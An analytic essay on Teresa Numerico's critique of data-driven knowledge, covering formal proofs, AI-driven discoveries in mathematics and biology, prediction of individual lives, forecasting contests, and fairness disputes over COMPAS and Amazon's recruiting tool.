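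A computer can check every step of a proof, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. In Lean, 2 minus 5 is 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives, so a careless translation can yield a theorem that is true but not the one intended. Four days after the 6 October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Husserl asked for this kind of attention to what symbols stand for.

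Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts have yet to turn into understanding. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson makes the same point in *If math is more than proof* (2026), in terms close to Numerico's. He writes that mathematicians treated proofs as a proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses value when machines produce proofs without that understanding. He proposes that universities give credit for good explanations as they have for new proofs. Such explanations would also have practical uses. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do all sorts of new things.

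That work has started. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) goes through proofs from OpenAI's October release and separates what the model borrowed from what seems new. One proof concerns Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space, which are sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. The proof reuses several known estimates and methods, but an initial search of the literature on the problem found no match for its central construction. In this case explanation is following discovery, which is possible because the whole argument is available to read.

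### An enzyme with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that fits Anderson's essay much better. About 950 copies of its model Claude, working together, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. CNN reported in October that nobody yet knew what the new system did.

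Human scientists found CRISPR itself in the same order. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium but did not know what they were for. In 2005, several groups saw that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and some suggested that these stretches were a record of past infections. Philosophers call this step abduction, inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the facts. The hypothesis could have been wrong, and in 2007 a team working on dairy bacteria tested it by adding and removing the matching stretches. The bacteria's resistance to the virus changed accordingly.

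The pattern found in 1987 was knowledge, and so is the pattern Anthropic reported, if the enzymes are where the agents reported them. Other biologists can check this in the same databases. But nobody could have built a gene editor from the repeats alone, and experiments like the one in 2007 still had to be done when Anthropic made its announcement.

Opacity matters more to the dispute over who found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Outsiders can check whether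 the enzymes exist without Anthropic's help, but they would need Anthropic's records to determine how much the agents did by themselves, so Numerico's complaint about accountability is justified on this point.

### Illusions of understanding

In the 2025 essay, Numerico adopts a warning from the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett. They argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. Researchers may mistake an accurate prediction for a deep explanation. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are limited to those the tools can test, or treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its data and its makers' views. Messeri and Crockett feared that scientists would then produce more research but understand less.

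Messeri and Crockett drew on a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how these work. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Messeri and Crockett did not test whether AI leads scientists to overestimate their understanding in this way.

Later studies give them some support. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group without it, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. They were not scientists, and misjudging one's score is not quite the same as misjudging one's understanding. In January 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 41.3 million research papers. Scientists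 who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. This fits the fear of a narrower science, though the finding is itself a correlation, and ambitious scientists in crowded fields may have taken up AI sooner.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a reason not to blame such illusions on the opacity of the programs. She argues that understanding depends on how much independent evidence connects a model to the thing it predicts. Dermatologists already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so a program that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can trace its calculations. A program that guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no comparable evidence behind it, and tracing its calculations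 would not supply any. Sullivan's argument seems right, and it explains why the new enzymes are a promising clue to biologists who have studied CRISPR for decades but would have meant little in 1980.

### Who controls the checking

In the abstract SIpEIA printed for its February 2026 conference, Numerico sees a risk of "epistemic rupture", because creating knowledge is changing from a public, collective effort into a private one run for profit. She argues that people who rely on algorithmic systems they cannot inspect may lose the shared standards they use to decide what to believe. She is writing about the social sciences, and adds that people, unlike natural phenomena, respond to the stories told about them.

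This is a stronger argument than the one about the telescope, because it does not depend on algorithms being impossible to understand. OpenAI's announcement of 26 October illustrates both sides of it. The company made the local smoothing proof available for anyone to check, but it kept a result in physics private and left a group of outside experts to decide how to release it. Physicists outside that group could not test the result until someone let them see it. The Chinese portal Phoenix (2026) reports in *OpenAI Announces Three Breakthroughs, but Researchers Are Unhappy with How It Released Them* that researchers who spoke to The Verge asked why OpenAI should choose the experts at all.

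## Can patterns in past data justify decisions about individual people?

Numerico is mainly concerned with decisions such as a bank's refusal of a loan because of a credit score. The applicant can rarely check such a decision, whereas anyone who doubts a published proof can check it. In the *Trópos* paper, Numerico identifies two assumptions behind the systems that lenders, employers and courts use. One is induction, that what happened in the past will happen again. The other is similarity, that people whom a system classes as alike in some respects will act alike.

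Suppose a 26-year-old waiter who rents his flat asks for a loan. The lender finds 200 past borrowers with the same age, job and housing, sees that 60 of them failed to repay, and estimates his risk of default at 30%. This is a good estimate only if he resembles those 200 in whatever made them repay or default, and if the next few years resemble the years in which they borrowed. Real systems usually use machine learning instead of looking up matches, but their estimates depend on the same two assumptions.

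In *Tecnologia digitale, dati e algoritmi per riorganizzare gli schemi dell’esperienza cognitiva* ("Digital Technology, Data and Algorithms for Reorganising the Patterns of Cognitive Experience", 2020), Numerico objects to assuming either induction or similarity. She calls induction a strongly conservative assumption about society because it leaves out the unexpected. Similarity means playing down the differences between members of a group, and she argues that all discrimination starts when people attribute a group's characteristics to its members regardless of what each has done. But nobody can avoid these assumptions entirely. A doctor who prescribes a drug because it worked in a trial relies on both. Whether they justify a decision depends on how well they hold in that case, which researchers can often measure.

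### Groups and individuals

In her essay for the round table that Semi introduced, Numerico argues that statistics supports forecasts about a series of cases as a whole, not about any single case. Wisconsin's Supreme Court made nearly the same point in 2016 about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A Wisconsin judge had told Eric Loomis, while sentencing him, that COMPAS had identified him as an individual at high risk to the community. The Supreme Court let judges go on using the scores but required a written warning explaining, among other things, that the scores rest on group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

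Group figures are still relevant to individuals. If the lender knows nothing else about the waiter, 30% is a sensible estimate. But he belongs to many groups at once. Perhaps 30% of young waiters who rent default, but only 5% of people who have never missed a phone bill do, and he belongs to both groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it in 1866. More data can help the lender look at narrower groups, but narrower groups contain fewer past cases.

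Numerico also describes the step from a pattern to a judgement about one person as abduction, which she compares to a detective's reasoning. She objects that nobody has validated this step. Strictly speaking, a reoffending score is induction, since it extends past cases to a future one without explaining anything. It becomes abduction when somebody treats the score as evidence of what the person is like, as the judge seems to have done with Loomis. A borrower may have missed payments because he is reckless, because he was ill or because his employer paid him late. A lender can stop at the score without looking for the further evidence a detective would need.

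Counting outcomes can show that probability scores for people are wrong, just as it can for rain forecasts, although Numerico says that probabilistic results are never false. If an employer hires 100 people whom a system scored as 70% likely to stay a year, and only 40 stay, the scores were too high.

Numerico could make a stronger argument from her own example of recruitment. An employer never sees rejected applicants at work, so he cannot find out whether the system wrongly rejected any of them. Passing the counting test is also not enough. If 30% of all borrowers default, a lender who predicts a 30% risk of default for everyone will pass the test perfectly while knowing nothing about any particular borrower.

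### How predictable are people's lives?

Sociologists have tested whether detailed records can distinguish one person's future from another's. An American survey has followed children born in large cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. In 2017 the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to use the survey's records up to age nine to predict six outcomes at fifteen, such as school grades and material hardship in the household. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models predicted poorly.

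The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best models reached only about 0.2 on several outcomes, which means their typical error was about a tenth smaller than from guessing the average.

Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height (R² of 0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent (0.63).

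Cantrell and colleagues also found that the complicated models did only slightly better than a simple formula that used one fact about each family. The median improvement in R² was 0.01. Height at first looked like an exception, because the formula for it used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height at nine relative to other children, the formula did almost as well as the best model.

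These results are strong evidence against the similarity assumption, at least over six years of childhood, because children with similar records went on to lead different lives. The results are not evidence that society changes too fast for prediction, since the researchers trained and tested their models on families who lived through the same years.

In 2023, Erika Montana and colleagues published a study of arrests in Chicago. They fitted models to data on older birth cohorts and used them to predict arrests between the ages of 17 and 24 in a younger cohort. The models consistently predicted too many arrests, because society had changed and arrests had become less common. Induction failed in just the way Numerico describes, and a court that judged someone by the older records would have overestimated how dangerous he was.

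Other data may allow better predictions. Cantrell and colleagues had so far used data on only about 2,100 families and had not tried the newest methods. Dutch and Nordic researchers can use government records on whole populations. But larger datasets do not always give better predictions. Cantrell's team cites a 2026 study by Elizaveta Sivak and colleagues in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large government register, mainly because the survey recorded whether people intended to have children.

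Even a weak prediction can be useful to someone who makes many decisions. A lender with 100,000 loans profits from guessing slightly better than average, because its mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The waiter applies only once, and a later applicant's good luck doesn't make up for a mistake about him. I think this is the most defensible form of Numerico's complaint about groups and individuals.

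### What the forecasting contests add

In her reply at the round table, Numerico claims more broadly that using data is justified only in a stable world and gives no assurance of reliability outside it. AI forecasters are now good enough to cast doubt on this. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks AI systems and professional forecasters the same questions about future events. In 2026 these included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file by mid-March to sell shares. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, though four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with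 superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes a similar result on another test, against people with outstanding forecasting records.

Car sales and share offerings are hardly stable, so Numerico's claim is too broad. But forecasters have advantages on these questions that they lack when judging one person. The questions usually resolve within months and concern public events that journalists and analysts write about, whereas there is no daily news about whether a particular nine-year-old will do well at school. Metaculus also learns the outcome whatever the bots predicted, while an employer doesn't find out how the applicants he rejected would have done. Mistakes about people can also do more harm, since a court that is wrong about a defendant may keep him in jail, while a bot that is wrong about Tesla only loses points.

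### Predictions that change what happens

People also react to predictions about themselves. Numerico contrasts them with hurricanes, which are not affected by how strong we think they are. In the 2025 essay she adds that when powerful institutions predict, they also partly prescribe. Suppose a bank decides that cafés in one district are risky and stops lending to them. Some then close for lack of money, and the bank records the closures as evidence that the district was risky. Because the prediction helped cause the closures, checking it against them will make it look accurate.

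She overstates this in the 2020 paper by writing that predictive methods inevitably make their predictions come true, even random ones. People can also use a prediction to prevent what it predicts. Wisconsin's schools, for example, use an early warning system to find pupils at risk of dropping out, so that teachers can help. In 2023, Juan Perdomo and colleagues examined nearly a decade of its records. The system ranked pupils' risks accurately, and flagging pupils did not make them drop out. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, though the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

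Perdomo's team also found that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts. This supports Numerico in an unexpected way. The individual predictions were good but unnecessary, because the main differences in risk were between places.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Numerico (2021) argues that bias starts with abstraction, because anyone who sorts cases into groups has to treat some differences as important and ignore others. In her view, this bias is unavoidable, but it becomes unjust when people hide these choices inside a technical system and use the results to make decisions about someone's job or parole. She makes this argument in *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere* ("The Inevitable Discrimination of a Narrow System of Power"), a newspaper review of a book by the programmer Aurélie Jean.

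Numerico's main example is a tool that Amazon developed in the 2010s to rate job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers made it ignore these terms but could not be sure that it would not use others in the same way, and the company abandoned the project. Amazon had used past CVs as a proxy for ability, but they reflected who had applied and succeeded in a male-dominated industry.

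Removing sex or race from the data does not solve this problem, because other facts can stand in for them. Following the media theorist Wendy Chun, Numerico gives the example of a Chicago police list of people likely to kill or be killed. She writes that the police did not need to use race, because information about people's neighbourhoods could produce the same discrimination.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

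Numerico says it is impossible to assess the reliability of tools such as COMPAS, because their reliability depends on how people prepared the training data and what they counted as a correlation. But in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica assessed COMPAS without this information. It obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did face new charges, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

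Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied with a different measure, and both its figures and ProPublica's were correct. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's definition, so a higher-risk rating predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

To see why, suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In the first, 50 will reoffend, and in the second, 20 will. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

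- In the first group it catches 30 reoffenders. Since these make up 60% of the people flagged, it must flag 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. That is 40% of the 50 who would not have reoffended.
- In the second group it catches 12 reoffenders and must flag 20 people, 8 of them wrongly. That is 10% of the 80 who would not have reoffended.

The tool is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups, and its warnings are equally trustworthy, yet an innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to get one. Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in 2017. Write *p* for the share of a group who reoffend, *v* for the share of flagged people who do, and *c* for the share of reoffenders caught. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

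*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

If *p* differs between two groups but *v* and *c* are the same for both, the wrongful flags will be unequal, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016. Better programming cannot remove the conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

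ProPublica's figures refute Numerico's claim that nobody can assess COMPAS, but they measure new charges rather than new crimes, and this limit supports her. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents are more likely to face charges for the same behaviour, and a tool that predicts charges well will rate them as more dangerous. Comparing the scores with police records cannot show how much of the difference comes from policing.

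Whether courts should use such a tool also depends on how well people do without it. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked online volunteers to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. Individual volunteers were correct about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues got similar results from the same records in 2020, but they found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets, particularly when participants, like judges in most cases, got no immediate feedback on their predictions.

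In 2018, Kleinberg and another group of colleagues compared an algorithm with judges making bail decisions in New York. They could not observe whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, so they relied partly on the fact that some judges release many more people than others who handle similar cases. In their simulation, the algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in missed court dates. But Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment when they studied the use of risk scores in practice. Judges in Virginia received the scores at sentencing but often departed from them, for example to be lenient with young defendants.

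Numerico accepts that human judgement can always fail, but in the 2020 paper she defends it because people can take responsibility, change their minds and negotiate. The Virginia judges' leniency towards the young may be an example. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises their risk scores, but a judge may think it makes them less to blame.

### The 2025 round table

The three scholars who answered Numerico in *Rassegna Italiana di Sociologia* shared most of her suspicion of these systems but disagreed with her about where the problem comes from and what to do about it.

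Paola Rudan, a political theorist at the University of Bologna, thinks Numerico makes the categories in data sound too much like choices that designers could have made differently. Rudan argues that these categories come from long-standing relations of domination between men and women, or between white people and others. For example, the profiles and ratings on websites that match households with domestic workers present women as naturally suited to care while devaluing the work of Black and migrant women, and the companies make money from both. Reprogramming might correct some discriminatory results, but it would leave this division of labour in place. Rudan also doubts the democratic oversight that Numerico hopes for, because she thinks market-oriented politics and the algorithms themselves have already weakened it. She places her hopes in collective action by people whom the systems sort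 into separate groups.

Laura Sartori, a sociologist also at Bologna, is closer to Numerico but wants more attention to power along the whole chain of production. She observes that researchers who write about biased data often neglect power, and the other way round. Behind the systems are poorly paid people, many of them in Africa and Latin America, who label the images and text used for training. Sartori also describes a system with which Rotterdam looked for welfare fraud between 2017 and 2021. It treated sex, migrant background and knowledge of Dutch as signs of a tendency to cheat. She recommends involving everyone affected in the design of such systems. (Her account of Amazon is less reliable. She writes that the company noticed the problem after only men were being hired and promoted, whereas Reuters reported that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them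 alone.)

The sharpest criticism came from Tiziano Bonini, a media sociologist at the University of Siena. He praises Numerico's treatment of abduction as original, but says her general approach is already widely accepted and adds nothing to what scholars know about AI as a political artefact. He wants a more explicit critique of capitalism and more history, since governments were turning people into data with birth certificates and social security numbers long before computers. He also finds her call for critical education vague and potentially paternalistic. In his research with Emiliano Treré, he met delivery workers and others who could not define an algorithm but had learned to trick one. Bonini thinks social scientists should learn from such people before teaching them.

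Numerico replies that her research has mainly political aims, but that her contribution is to refute the claim that these systems are infallible. She welcomes Bonini's examples and thinks that theory and practical resistance can strengthen each other. She agrees that platforms continue older forms of capitalism, but adds that they can take a share of every transaction without owning the hotel rooms or vehicles, while workers and smaller firms carry the risk. She thinks regulation, education and practical action should form a single strategy. She responds to Rudan mainly by listing technical weaknesses, such as the false statements that generative models produce. This does not answer Rudan's objection, which was about who would have the power to impose democratic control.

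Her most concrete proposal is that people should be able to challenge a system's training data and also its objective function, the quantity its developers tell it to maximise or minimise. Rotterdam could have used its records to look for families who were entitled to help but had not claimed it. Different people would then have received a letter, for a different reason. The proposal partly meets Bonini's request for practical content, but Numerico does not explain who would organise the challenge or what would happen if the developers refused.

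She also wants a change in what counts as good knowledge. She argues that scholars in the humanities and social sciences recognise that everyone knows the world from a particular position, and are used to several interpretations of the same thing. In the 2021 review, Numerico applies this to diversity, arguing that it requires technology companies to take other ways of thinking seriously as well as hire more women and minorities. She also writes there that political problems with conflicting interests have no optimal solution. COMPAS supports this claim, because no calculation can determine which error rates should be equal, and defendants, victims and judges may reasonably disagree.

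In the 2025 essay she goes further and says that we must give up the universality of knowledge and truth. The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe counts against this. ProPublica's figures were hard to dismiss because Northpointe could recompute them from the same records, whatever its position or interests.
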